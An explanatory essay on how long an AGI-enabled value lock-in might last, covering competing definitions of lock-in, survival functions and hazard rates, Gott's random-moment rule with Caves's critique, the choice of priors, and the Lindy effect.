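# How long would a value lock-in last? Estimating the lifespan of something without precedent

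## What value lock-in is and how lifespans are measured

Value lock-in is an event after which the values held by all powerful actors stay, with high probability, within a much smaller set than was possible before. Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could cause lock-in, and that it could last for millions of years or longer. No such lock-in has happened yet, so it is hard to estimate how long one would last.

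In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill describes one way a value lock-in might happen. Suppose that after AGI is developed, a single country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. It then either lets the AGI run the country or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places. Because later systems will learn and change as they work, the regime reloads the original copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them directly.

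AI companies already train their models on documents they call constitutions. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes Anthropic's description of its own as "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave". But these documents govern commercial products, and the companies can revise them. In MacAskill's picture, the people or machines that could revise the text don't want to.

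### Could not change, or would not

Whether they *could* revise it is a separate question, on which definitions of lock-in differ. In *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term potential, Ord (2020) describes civilisation getting locked into a bad set of futures: extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. He defines lock-in as key aspects of the future having become "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum wiki entry *Value lock-in* similarly describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

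Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject this kind of definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the most detailed treatment of the subject. To call a change impossible, one has to say for whom it is impossible and what options they have. This is awkward for an AI system whose builders made it averse to certain changes, because it is unclear whether the system is unable to make them or will just never want to.

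Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of probability. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Global value lock-in applies this to the values of powerful actors. They also count lock-ins that eventually end, provided these last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is. One of their examples ends after a billion years, when Earth's descendants meet an alien civilisation. They acknowledge as a drawback that the definition groups a rash decision to lock in somebody's first guess with a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind.

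MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but still prefers a different term. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in the central cases people could leave and don't. Defining it as any state that persists with high probability also works poorly. A loose standard of persistence includes things that nobody would call lock-in, and a strict one excludes a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. An event can have very long-term effects even if nothing stays fixed. If the United States rather than China became the world's dominant power after superintelligence, its system of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still matter for the very long run.

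MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have occurred, that are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that predictably change the expected value of the far future. On this view, lock-in is a large amount of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp threshold.

The definition in terms of values makes a lifespan easier to estimate because it gives a start and an end. The lifespan runs from the lock-in event until some powerful actor adopts values from outside the reduced set. It is much harder to say when the effects of an American rather than a Chinese victory would end. Even under the values definition, the estimate depends on how broadly the set is defined, because a broad set lasts at least as long as any narrower set inside it. For example, if "this constitution, as its drafters understood it" is a case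 of "some form of democracy", the broader set cannot end before the narrower one. A forecaster can therefore lengthen an estimate just by describing the locked-in values more loosely.

### Four questions that run together

People making claims about lock-in often mix up whether it is feasible, whether it will happen, how long it would last, and what exactly would last.

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about feasibility. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and it gives a probability of at least 20% that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. That figure is the probability that such a society is possible, not a forecast of whether anyone will want one or manage to build it.

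MacAskill thinks it is reasonably likely that events within present lifetimes will have persistent, path-dependent effects. In the same essay, he expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. But this is an estimate of how much will be settled, and we can't infer from it how long a lock-in would last.

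The lifespan of a lock-in is how long it holds, given that it happens. Tarsney separates duration from other considerations in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future, and one common longtermist strategy is to bring about a better state of the world and hope it lasts. Tarsney breaks the value of this strategy into four factors: how much better the state is than its alternative, how far anyone can raise its probability, how persistent it is, and how persistent the alternative would have been. A state is persistent if it has a low probability of ending per unit of time, and Tarsney applies this equally to values, institutions and the survival of civilisation. It is hard to make something both important and persistent, though persistence alone is easy to achieve. Tarsney points out that someone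 who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be reasonably confident that it will still be there in a million years.

Someone who gives lock-in a 20% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of lasting a million years if it does, should multiply the two and put 10% on lock-in both happening and lasting that long. Evidence that lock-in will happen may not be evidence that it would last.

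Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, uses "lock-in" for a situation in which the main features of a society stay fixed with no end in sight, perhaps for billions of years. His two examples of such features are who holds power and which religion or ideology prevails. Either can last without the other, since a dynasty can convert to a new religion and a religion can outlive every dynasty that professed it. MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether any particular person or regime does.

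The text of the Bible has lasted very well, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that nobody can now determine what its authors would have thought about moral dilemmas that new technologies raise, because they didn't write down enough of their views. The stored AGI in MacAskill's picture is meant to solve this problem by preserving an interpreter along with the words.

Bryant (2003), in *Stopping Time*, examines an attempt to make a value permanent by writing it into the US Constitution. Supporters of the pro-slavery Corwin Amendment meant it to be irrevocable. Congress approved it in 1861, but too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. The Constitution is still in force after more than two centuries, so the measured lifespan depends on whether one tracks the institution or its legal protection of slavery.

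### Survival, hazard and prior

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, and it describes a lifespan in two equivalent ways. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the thing lasts longer than time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the probability per unit of time that it ends at t, given that it has lasted until then. Each determines the other. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, puts the relation in words: survival decays exponentially in the area under the hazard curve. In symbols,

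S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If a regime has a constant 1 in 200 chance of falling each year, the area under its hazard curve after t years is t/200, so its chance of surviving that long is S(t) = e^(−t/200). The mean lifespan is 200 years. The median is shorter, about 139 years, because a few long-lived cases pull up the mean. The chance of reaching 1,000 years is e^(−5), or 0.7%.

Under a constant hazard, the regime's age does not affect how much longer it is likely to last, as with a radioactive atom. If the regime reaches its thousandth year, its chance of lasting another thousand is again 0.7%, and its expected remaining life is again 200 years.

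At the example's hazard of 1 in 200 a year, the probability of lasting a million years is e^(−5,000), a decimal with more than two thousand zeros before the first nonzero digit. For even odds of lasting a million years, the hazard has to be about 1 in 1.4 million a year, some 7,000 times lower. For even odds of lasting a billion years, it has to be a thousand times lower still. Writers on lock-in don't always say which timescale they mean. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests only that the constitution of a global government could last for "an extremely long time".

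One can also calculate a hazard from a forecast. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that humanity would not survive the coming century at 50%. Tarsney calculates that this equals a constant hazard of roughly 0.69% a year, slightly higher than that of the regime in the example.

Many things do not have a constant hazard. In humans, it rises exponentially in later life, so the expected remaining lifespan shrinks with age. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) describes hazard curves as varying enormously between species, and cites the naked mole rat as a mammal whose hazard is nearly constant.

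Hazard can also fall with age, as it does for AI agents, where "survival" means getting through a task without failing. Ord had assumed that their hazard was constant, but dropped that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard survival curve with an extra parameter, k, that sets the direction of the hazard. The hazard falls with time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. For every model tested, k was below 1, at around 0.6.

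The next table applies the same curve to three imaginary regimes. Each has a median lifespan of 139 years, like the regime in the example, and they differ only in k.

| Hazard rate | Chance that a new regime lasts a century | Chance that a 500-year-old regime lasts another century | Chance that a new regime lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 57% | 84% | 10% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 61% | 61% | 0.7% |
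| Rising (k = 2) | 70% | 2% | about 2 in 10 quadrillion |

The three are fairly hard to tell apart over the first century without data on many regimes, but by a thousand years they differ enormously. For very long lifespans, the typical lifespan therefore matters less than whether the hazard rises or falls with age.

In practice people have to infer the hazard rate, which requires a prior, meaning the probabilities they assign to possible lifespans before making an observation. They can get these by assigning probabilities to hazard rates. Suppose an observer does not know whether a new regime has a constant hazard of 1 in 200 a year or 1 in 20,000, and considers the two equally likely. The probability that the regime lasts 10,000 years is then about 30%, nearly all of it from the lower hazard. A more sceptical observer, who initially gives the lower hazard only a 1% chance, gets 0.6%.

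If the regime survives its first thousand years, both observers shift towards the lower hazard, because surviving that long would be very surprising at 1 in 200 and unremarkable at 1 in 20,000. The first observer raises the probability of the lower hazard from 50% to 99%, and the sceptic raises it from 1% to 59%. They still disagree, but a lot less. Before the regime exists, they have no survival record to learn from, so the fifty-fold gap between their forecasts comes entirely from their priors.

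### Counting similar cases

Researchers usually estimate a hazard rate by counting completed lifespans. Human life tables draw on millions of them, so, as Ord notes, one more person's survival to a given age barely changes the estimate. Fossils allow a similar count for species. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes a simple test that plots the number of surviving species against time and checks which kind of axes gives the straightest line. A straight line with only the vertical axis logarithmic indicates a constant extinction risk. If the line is straightest with both axes logarithmic, the curve is a power law, and a species' extinction risk falls with age. The test indicated a constant risk for artiodactyls, the order of mammals that includes deer, pigs and camels.

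Even with real data, estimates at the extremes can remain uncertain. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and a rival curve fit the data on AI agents about equally well, but their estimates of how long a task can be before the success rate drops below 99% differ by a factor of twenty.

Researchers disagree about whether value lock-in has any precedents to count. A sceptic can point to the history of states and creeds, in which rulers who declared their rule permanent turned out to be wrong. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that past instability is weak evidence, because it came from causes such as invasion, the deaths of leaders and revolt, which AGI might remove. If they are right, past regimes are too different to count as precedents, and there are no relevant cases rather than the many failed attempts at permanence that the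 sceptic would count.

*AGI and Lock-in* defines the probability that an institution will last by what a hyper-informed observer would predict after seeing the paths of millions of civilisations similar to ours. Such an observer could draw up a life table. Human forecasters have only one civilisation to study, which is still going and has about five thousand years of written records. Even if every past state and creed counts as a similar case, none of them can have been seen to last a million years.

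## Gott's argument from a random moment of observation

Even without a life table, a forecaster usually knows how old something is. Gott's rule, named after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, estimates how much longer it will last from its age alone. If something has existed for A years, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(1+Y) of lasting at least another Y × A years. A 100-year-old regime, for example, would have a 50% chance of lasting at least another 100 years and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting at least another million years.

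Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, an article for New Scientist, traces the rule to a summer holiday in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall after graduating from Harvard. The Wall was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he hadn't come to watch the Wall go up or come down, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its existence. That gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life was over and three times its present age remained. If he was at the end, three quarters were over and only a third of its age remained. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

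### From a random moment to a formula

To turn this into a general rule, call the total lifespan T. If the visit falls at a random moment, the fraction of the lifespan that is already over, A/T, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It has a one-quarter chance of being at most one quarter, and in general a chance x of being at most x. The future is at least Y times the past exactly when T is at least (1+Y) times A, which is when A/T is at most 1/(1+Y). So

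P(future ≥ Y × A) = 1/(1+Y).

Setting Y to 1/3 gives 75%, and setting it to 3 gives 25%. The difference is the 50% that Gott quoted at the Wall.

Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993 as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. There he switched to 95% intervals, the usual standard in science, which leave out the first and last fortieth of the lifespan. If one fortieth is over, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if only one fortieth is left, it is 1/39 as long. This gives the Wall in 1969 between about 11 weeks and 312 years more. Under the Copernican principle, observers should assume, without evidence to the contrary, that their place in space or time is not special. This extends Copernicus's discovery that the Earth is not at the centre of things.

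Gott's best-known application is to Homo sapiens. Taking the species to be 200,000 years old, he gives it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The same formula gives it a 1 in 6 chance of lasting at least another million years. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) compares the 95% interval with an estimate from other mammals, whose species last two million years on average. If they face a constant risk of extinction, their 95% interval is 50,000 to 7.4 million years. Gott finds the similarity sobering, but it is partly a coincidence of timing. When Homo sapiens was 20,000 years old, his formula would have put the upper limit at 780,000 years, while the estimate from mammals would have been the same as today.

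Gott limits where the rule applies. Wedding guests shouldn't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because they came specifically to see its beginning. It also fails for the age of the universe, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang. He accepts that people can predict their own lifespans better from statistics on those who have died. Yet in the same article he invites readers to apply the rule to their current relationship, employer and country, even though there are plenty of similar cases to count for each.

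### The record of the 95% intervals

On 27 May 1993, the day the *Nature* paper came out, Gott began testing the rule on 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker*, ringing each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within their 95% intervals. *Marisol*, which had been open for 7 days, ran for 10 more, and *Cats*, which had been open for 3,885 days, ran for another 2,663. Ord reports that by 2016, 42 had closed, all within their intervals.

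A larger test used the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. By July 2003, Gott counted 295 correct predictions, 17 wrong ones and one undecided, a success rate of 94.55%. This count assumed that nobody would stay in office past the age of 100. He also calculated from actuarial tables that the intervals would be right for 96% of people alive that day. They are most accurate for the middle-aged and less accurate for the very young and very old.

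The upper end of each interval the rule gives is about 1,500 times the lower. After Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. Using the terms of previous presidents, Gott narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms, re-election rates and the risks of death, resignation and impeachment narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office after 2,795 more days. Gott compares the rule to a telescope that correctly locates a source within a large box, and the added information to a better telescope that locates it within a smaller one. He recommends the rule for cases where nobody has such information, such as the lifespan of an intelligent species.

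In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober says he thinks these tests are weak, like checking that a coin is fair by seeing whether a hundred tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads. Gott's premise makes the much more specific prediction that the observation should be as likely to fall in the first twentieth of a show's run as in the second, the third and so on. A referee for Sober's paper checked this for the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002. The counts for the four quarters of the run were 9, 11, 7 and 11, close to the 9.5 each that Gott's premise predicts.

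Sober suggests that Broadway shows may therefore tend to last longer the longer they have been running. But the count doesn't support this, because it would have come out about the same even if every show had run for exactly one year, as long as their opening dates were spread evenly.

### What changes once the age is known

This is the core of the objection by the physicist Carlton Caves, who read about the rule in The New Yorker and thought it had to be wrong. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) sets out the mathematics, and its sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008), gives a simpler version in pictures.

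Suppose a huge number of things begin at random times and last for different lengths of time, and we pick one that is in progress now without looking at its age. The present is equally likely to fall anywhere within its lifespan, however long that is, so there is a 50% chance that more than half is still to come. The formula 1/(1+Y) holds for every value of Y and for any mixture of lifespans. Caves compares it to a fan at a baseball game announcing that half the crowd are in the first half of their lives, which would impress nobody. It doesn't follow that a 60-year-old in the crowd has a 50% chance of reaching 120, a prediction that would get people's attention.

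When the observer learns the age, the relevant cases are no longer everything in progress, but only things that have reached age A. What fraction of these last until (1+Y)A depends on the survival function:

P(future ≥ Y × A, given age A) = S((1+Y)A) / S(A).

Learning the age rules out total lifespans shorter than A but leaves the relative probabilities of longer ones unchanged. The randomness of the visit no longer affects the answer, which depends entirely on the prior.

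Suppose a regime has a constant 1 in 200 chance of ending each year. At 20 years old, it has a 90% chance of lasting at least another 20 years, but at 500 it has only an 8% chance of lasting another 500. Gott's rule gives 50% in both cases. Yet if many such regimes were each observed at a random moment, about half would go on to double their age, because the rule's underestimates for young regimes balance its overestimates for old ones.

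In Caves's most extreme example, terrorists lock someone in a room and explain that poison gas will fill it 30 minutes after they start a timer. The captive wakes, sees from the timer that 20 minutes have passed, and knows that exactly 10 remain. Gott's rule instead gives a two-thirds chance that at least 10 minutes remain and a 50% chance that at least 20 do. If the timer's display were broken, the captive could reasonably treat the present as a random moment in the 30 minutes, but would have no elapsed time to put into the formula.

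Caves's expression equals 1/(1+Y) at every age only if the survival function is a power law that falls in proportion to 1/t. The hazard is then one divided by the age, so it is 1% a year for a 100-year-old regime and 0.1% a year for a 1,000-year-old one. Anyone who uses the rule to forecast how long a particular regime will last is assuming that its hazard falls with age in this way.

### Six old dogs

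Caves proposed a bet to find out whether Gott believed his own forecasts. In late 1999 he emailed his department at the University of New Mexico asking about pet dogs, and placed in his personnel file a notarised list of the 24 he found. Six were over ten years old. For each of these he offered to bet $1,000, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its current age. Under Gott's rule each dog had a 50% chance of reaching that age, so Gott could expect to win $3,000 on the six bets, with an 11% chance of an overall loss.

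Gott declined, telling a reporter for Physics World, "I don't do bets" (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). He also objected that Caves had biased the sample, and predicted that the 95% intervals would be right for about 95% of the 24 dogs. *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz, 2000), an essay in The New York Times, reports the same answer and Caves's retort that Gott evidently didn't believe his rule for the dogs. When Caves contacted the owners again in 2008, all six dogs had died, and he would have won $6,000.

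Gott is right that the oldest dogs in a group are unrepresentative, and his intervals seemed likely to hold for the group as a whole. Four months after the list closed, all 24 dogs had passed their lower limits, and only two puppies had any prospect of exceeding their upper ones. But he also writes that the rule should work for "your dog", since it is unlikely to be special. Caves's six dogs were special because they were old, and an owner who knows that the dog is thirteen already knows this about it. The same problem arises when someone applies the rule to a regime or a species after looking up its age.

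### Right half the time and badly wrong

Ord uses a diagram to explain how the rule can pass Gott's tests and still lose Caves's bet. He draws each person's life as a horizontal bar from birth to death and stacks the bars with the longest at the bottom, so that their ends trace the survival curve. He then divides each bar into years and applies the rule in each one, predicting that the person will live for as long again as they have lived so far. The prediction is too low in the first half of each bar and too high in the second, so half of all the predictions are too low and half are too high, whatever the shape of the survival curve.

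Forecasters call a method calibrated if the things it gives a 50% chance happen half the time. Gott's rule can be calibrated without being accurate, which means making predictions close to the truth. Suppose everyone lived to exactly 80. The rule's median prediction would be 10 more years for a ten-year-old, who actually has 70 left, and 70 more for a 70-year-old, who has 10 left. Its average error over a whole life would be 40 years. A forecaster who had seen the death records would make no errors but would be no better calibrated.

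The 95% intervals would also be right 95% of the time in this population. They would contain the truth from age 2 to age 78 and fail for every one-year-old and every 79-year-old. A researcher who checked them against a cross-section of the population would find nothing wrong unless they first sorted the cases by age, as Caves did with the dogs. Gott's counts of shows and leaders mix all ages together, so they confirm that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day for Broadway and world politics. They don't show that any particular show or leader had the future that the rule assigned to it.

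Ord adds that if the survival curve falls as 1/t, the rule's median prediction has the smallest average error of any available prediction. So the case for using the rule on something of known age depends on having a good reason to start from a prior with that shape.

### The dispute over the prior

In a 1994 letter to Nature, P. Buch pointed out that Gott had left out the prior. Buch also worked out which prior would give Gott's result. Gott accepted the calculation and defended that prior.

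The derivation starts with a probability density for total lifespans proportional to 1/T, which makes a lifespan of 1 to 10 years as likely as one of 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000. This density is scale-invariant, meaning that it has the same form in years as in days. If something that lasts T years is observed at a random moment, it is equally likely to be seen at any age up to T, so the chance of finding it close to age A is proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/T² for all lifespans longer than A. The probability that the total lifespan exceeds t is then A/t, and setting t to (1+Y)A gives Gott's rule.

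Gott illustrates this with a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, after whom the 1/T prior is usually named. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town, sees a tram numbered 100, and wants to estimate how many trams the town has, assuming it numbers them from 1 upwards. Using the same calculation, Jeffreys finds a 50% chance of at least 200 trams and a 10% chance of at least 1,000.

Buch objected that the 1/T prior is not a real probability distribution, because its total is infinite. Gott replied that this is harmless, since the distribution after the observation has a finite total. Caves agrees, but he objects that the calculation leaves out a step. Long-lasting things are more likely to be in progress when someone looks, so finding something in progress is already evidence that it lasts a long time.

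If two kinds of regime begin in equal numbers, one lasting exactly 10 years and the other exactly 1,000, then at a random moment 100 long-lived regimes are in power for every short-lived one. Suppose an observer comes across a regime that is five years old. Long-lived regimes are 100 times as common among those in power, but each is 100 times less likely to be at that age. The two factors cancel, so the odds are even, as they were for a newly founded regime. Buch and Gott's calculation would put the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of the short-lived kind.

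In general, the missing factor is T, which cancels the factor of 1/T from the random moment. This leaves the original prior with lifespans shorter than A removed, in agreement with Caves's formula. The result matches Gott's rule only if the original prior is proportional to 1/T² instead of 1/T.

Both priors can lead to the rule because they describe different populations. The 1/T² prior covers everything that ever begins. In that population, ten times as many things last 1 to 10 years as last 10 to 100. But the longer-lasting ones last ten times as long, so at any given moment equal numbers from the two groups are in progress. The 1/T prior describes only these things in progress now. Caves notes the equivalence and gives a reason for choosing 1/T², which is that no other prior keeps its form when one rescales the past and the future together, assuming that the observation falls at no special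 time.

Confusing the two populations greatly changes the estimates for very long lifespans. Suppose someone applies the 1/T prior to all regimes that ever begin, capped at a billion years to keep the total finite, and then updates correctly on observing a 100-year-old regime. They would give it a 96% chance of lasting another century, compared with 50% under Gott's rule, and a 43% chance of reaching a million years, compared with 1 in 10,000. Someone using either method could describe their starting point as complete ignorance about time scales.

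Ord (2023) still derives the rule as Buch and Gott did, by reweighting a 1/T prior by 1/T. The derivation is valid if the prior covers things in progress, but Ord introduces the prior only as the one for an entity about whose lifespan we are maximally ignorant, which leaves open what population it covers. He does warn that the result depends on knowing exactly nothing, and that any further information about the kind of thing being studied will generally change it.

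### Is total ignorance ever a reason?

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defend Gott against Caves on this ground. They imagine a tourist who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two of them. A sign says that one has been erupting for some minutes and the other for some years. The tourist would not be surprised to see the first one stop, but would be astonished to see the second one stop. So it seems reasonable to expect the second to last longer, even though the tourist would have made the same guess for both without the sign.

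Their main reply to Caves is that Gott doesn't have to apply the 1/T prior to everything that ever begins. He can apply it directly to things that exist now, in which case it already includes the factor that Caves says is missing. They admit that rationality doesn't require this choice. But both geysers exist now, and it seems natural to make the same numerical forecast for each, in minutes for one and in years for the other. They also point out that Caves's correction assumes that starting times are spread evenly through history. If every member of a class existed now, for example, being in progress would be no evidence of a long lifespan.

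They also show that the rule is consistent over time. In 1979, when the Wall was 18 years old, Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 18 years. Someone who had made the forecast in 1969 and then updated on ten more years of survival would have reached the same figure.

Monton and Kierland concede that the rule seldom applies, because people nearly always know something about time scales. The Sun's finite lifetime, for example, arguably puts an upper limit on anything that happens on Earth. To predict how long a marriage will last, they recommend starting from what one knows about marriages. Old marriages may still have better prospects than new ones, but not in the ratio that Gott's formula gives. Monton and Kierland call this weaker pattern a "Gott-like shift", and they accept that some things, including people past infancy, show the opposite pattern. They end up defending the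 claim that age is often evidence of durability, which Caves could accept for any prior in which the hazard falls with age.

Sober doesn't think ignorance justifies even this much. Whether older things last longer is an empirical question, and the answer differs between kinds of things. He cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen's evidence that, within various taxonomic groups, a genus or family's risk of extinction does not depend on how long it has existed. For individual organisms, the risk of dying usually rises with age. For political leaders, the risk of losing power seems to fall with time in office. Gott himself mentions a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already spent in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would stay.

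Sober then asks whether the rule holds for things of a fixed age, a test that could refute it. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, so the rule implies that one in forty repressive regimes that reach 50 will last more than another 1,950 years. It also implies that one in forty barriers like the Berlin Wall that have stood for eight years will stand for more than another 312. Sober would bet against both predictions, though he offers no count of regimes or walls and expects most biologists to say that, in the absence of data, "you should go out and get some."

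Monton and Kierland answer that this is little help when the data are hard to get. Their point is fair for geysers on an unknown planet, but less so for governments, because people know a good deal about what ends ordinary regimes, even though nobody has a sample of million-year ones.

### Time scales in human institutions

Caves makes the same point with the journal Nature, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gave it a 1 in 5 chance of publishing for at least another 492 years. But institutions depend on their managers and supporters, who turn over within a generation or a lifetime. Caves models this with a time scale of 60 years, first using a constant hazard and then one that falls with age, but more slowly than under Gott's rule.

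| Assumption about the hazard | Chance of at least another 123 years | Chance of at least another 492 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule (hazard is 1 divided by age) | 50% | 20% |
| Falls more slowly, with a 60-year time scale | 31% | 3% |
| Constant at 1 in 60 a year | 13% | 0.03% |

The models differ by at most a factor of four for the next 123 years, but by a factor of about 700 at 492 years. Caves doesn't claim that either of his alternatives is correct. He says forecasters should include whatever time scales they can identify, and that current information about an institution, such as its finances, is usually more informative than its age. He would use Gott's rule only where no time scale can be found.

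### A discovery that brings a billion-year future

Gott has also used the random-moment argument against the idea that a new technology could make humanity's descendants last vastly longer. In the New Scientist article, he considers the suggestion that present discoveries might lead to intelligent machine species with better chances of survival. He replies that someone who expects such a discovery should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine?" He reasons that if a discovery guaranteed a billion-year future, nearly all intelligent observers in that lineage would live after it, so any one of them would be very unlikely to live in the century when it happened.

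If this argument works, it counts against forecasts that AGI will soon lock in a civilisation for a billion years, but only if that civilisation would contain many observers.

Caves's missing factor is more contentious when Gott's argument is applied to humanity, and counting Broadway closures can't settle the dispute. Gott could have visited Berlin in 1959 and found no Wall, so finding one there told him something about how long such walls last, but no human could have looked for humanity at a time when it didn't exist. Monton and Kierland cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that Gott's method is legitimate when the observer could only have looked during the thing's lifespan. On that view, the factor doesn't apply to the human species, and Gott's preference for shorter futures remains. Others, including the physicist Ken Olum, think that one's own existence is evidence for a larger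 number of observers, which restores the factor and cancels the preference. Sober rejects the whole setup because no chance process assigns people to centuries.

A regime is more like the Berlin Wall, because people can live before it begins and after it ends. Someone who comes across a regime without knowing its age can apply Gott's rule without a prior, but can't learn from it how many years the regime has left. If they know its age, they need a prior for how long regimes last. If they are present at its founding, they can't use the rule because, like Gott's wedding guest, they are not observing at a random moment.

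## The Lindy effect and what produces it

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted longer to have a longer expected remaining life. Gott's rule gives a similar forecast, but bases it on the assumption that we are observing the thing at a random moment in its lifespan. The Lindy effect is a claim about lifespans themselves, so it can be true of some kinds of things, such as books, and not others, such as dogs.

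The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a delicatessen in New York. In 1964 the writer Albert Goldman described a theory among its regulars about how to predict the rest of a comedian's career from their past exposure. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the regulars meant what is now called the Lindy effect. In *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used the name for the precise claim that however much a person has written so far, they will on average write the same amount again.

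Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, extended the idea to technologies, books and customs in *Antifragile* (2012). *Nassim Taleb*, a Farnam Street blog post about *Antifragile*, quotes a passage in which he compares a man with a book. A 40-year-old man can expect to live another 44 years, and a year later a little over 43. A book that has been in print for 40 years can expect another 40, and if it survives ten more it can expect another 50. Taleb adds that each year of survival "doubles the additional life expectancy", which doesn't fit his own example, where each year adds one year. Doubling every year would raise the book's life expectancy from 40 years to about 41,000 in ten years.

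### Broad and narrow versions

Taleb's official definition of the Lindy effect, given in a footnote, is the broad claim that life expectancy rises with age. Mandelbrot makes the narrower claim that the mean remaining life equals the present age. Other writers make that narrower claim about the median remaining life, which is the further time a thing has an even chance of surviving.

A falling hazard is enough to produce the broad version of the Lindy effect. The regime described earlier, with a median lifespan of 139 years and a hazard that falls along a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, has a median remaining life of 277 years at age 100, 560 years at age 1,000 and about 8,100 years at age one million. Its median remaining life never stops rising, but at a million years old it has only even odds of adding 0.8% to its age, whereas under the narrow median version it would have even odds of lasting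 another million years.

Taleb (2021), in *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news*, classifies lifespans by what happens to the ratio of expected total lifespan to present age as age increases. If the ratio stays above 1, the thing is Lindy. If it falls to 1, the thing ages and its remaining life expectancy shrinks. He treats the exponential as a borderline case, in which remaining life expectancy settles at a fixed number. The Weibull regime fits none of these descriptions. Its remaining life expectancy grows without limit, which makes it Lindy by the definition in Taleb's footnote, but its ratio falls to 1, so it is not Lindy by his mathematics.

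The narrow versions allow far fewer survival curves. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy’s Law*, a physics paper, connects them to the Pareto distribution, the power law that economists use for large incomes. Its survival function is

S(t) = (c/t)^α for t ≥ c,

where c is the shortest possible lifespan and the exponent α sets how fast survival falls. To see why the mean version requires this curve, write M(A) for the mean remaining life at age A. For any lifespan, the hazard at that age is (1 + M′(A))/M(A), where M′ is the rate at which M changes with age. If M is always p times the age, the hazard comes out as (1 + 1/p)/A, and a hazard of α/A makes survival fall as 1/t^α. So the lifespan is Pareto, with α = 1 + 1/p.

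If the median remaining life is always q times the age, the exponent is instead ln 2/ln(1 + q). (Strictly, the median condition also permits curves that ripple at regular intervals around a Pareto curve, but this is a curiosity.)

The mean and median remaining lifetime can't both equal the present age. The mean equals it when p = 1 and α = 2, while the median equals it when q = 1 and α = 1, which matches Gott's rule. The next table shows what each exponent implies for a 100-year-old regime. It also includes α = 1/2, which comes from a mechanism described below.

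| Exponent α | Hazard now | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life | Chance of reaching a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% a year | 41 years | 100 years | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 | 1% a year | 100 years | infinite | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.5% a year | 300 years | infinite | 1 in 100 |

Taleb (2011), in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, the mathematical appendix to his book, uses α = 2 "as is reasonable" and says that the exact multiplier matters little as long as the expectation lengthens. That is fair for choosing which books to read, but the multiplier matters a great deal for a forecast of a million years, because the table's top and bottom rows differ by a factor of a million.

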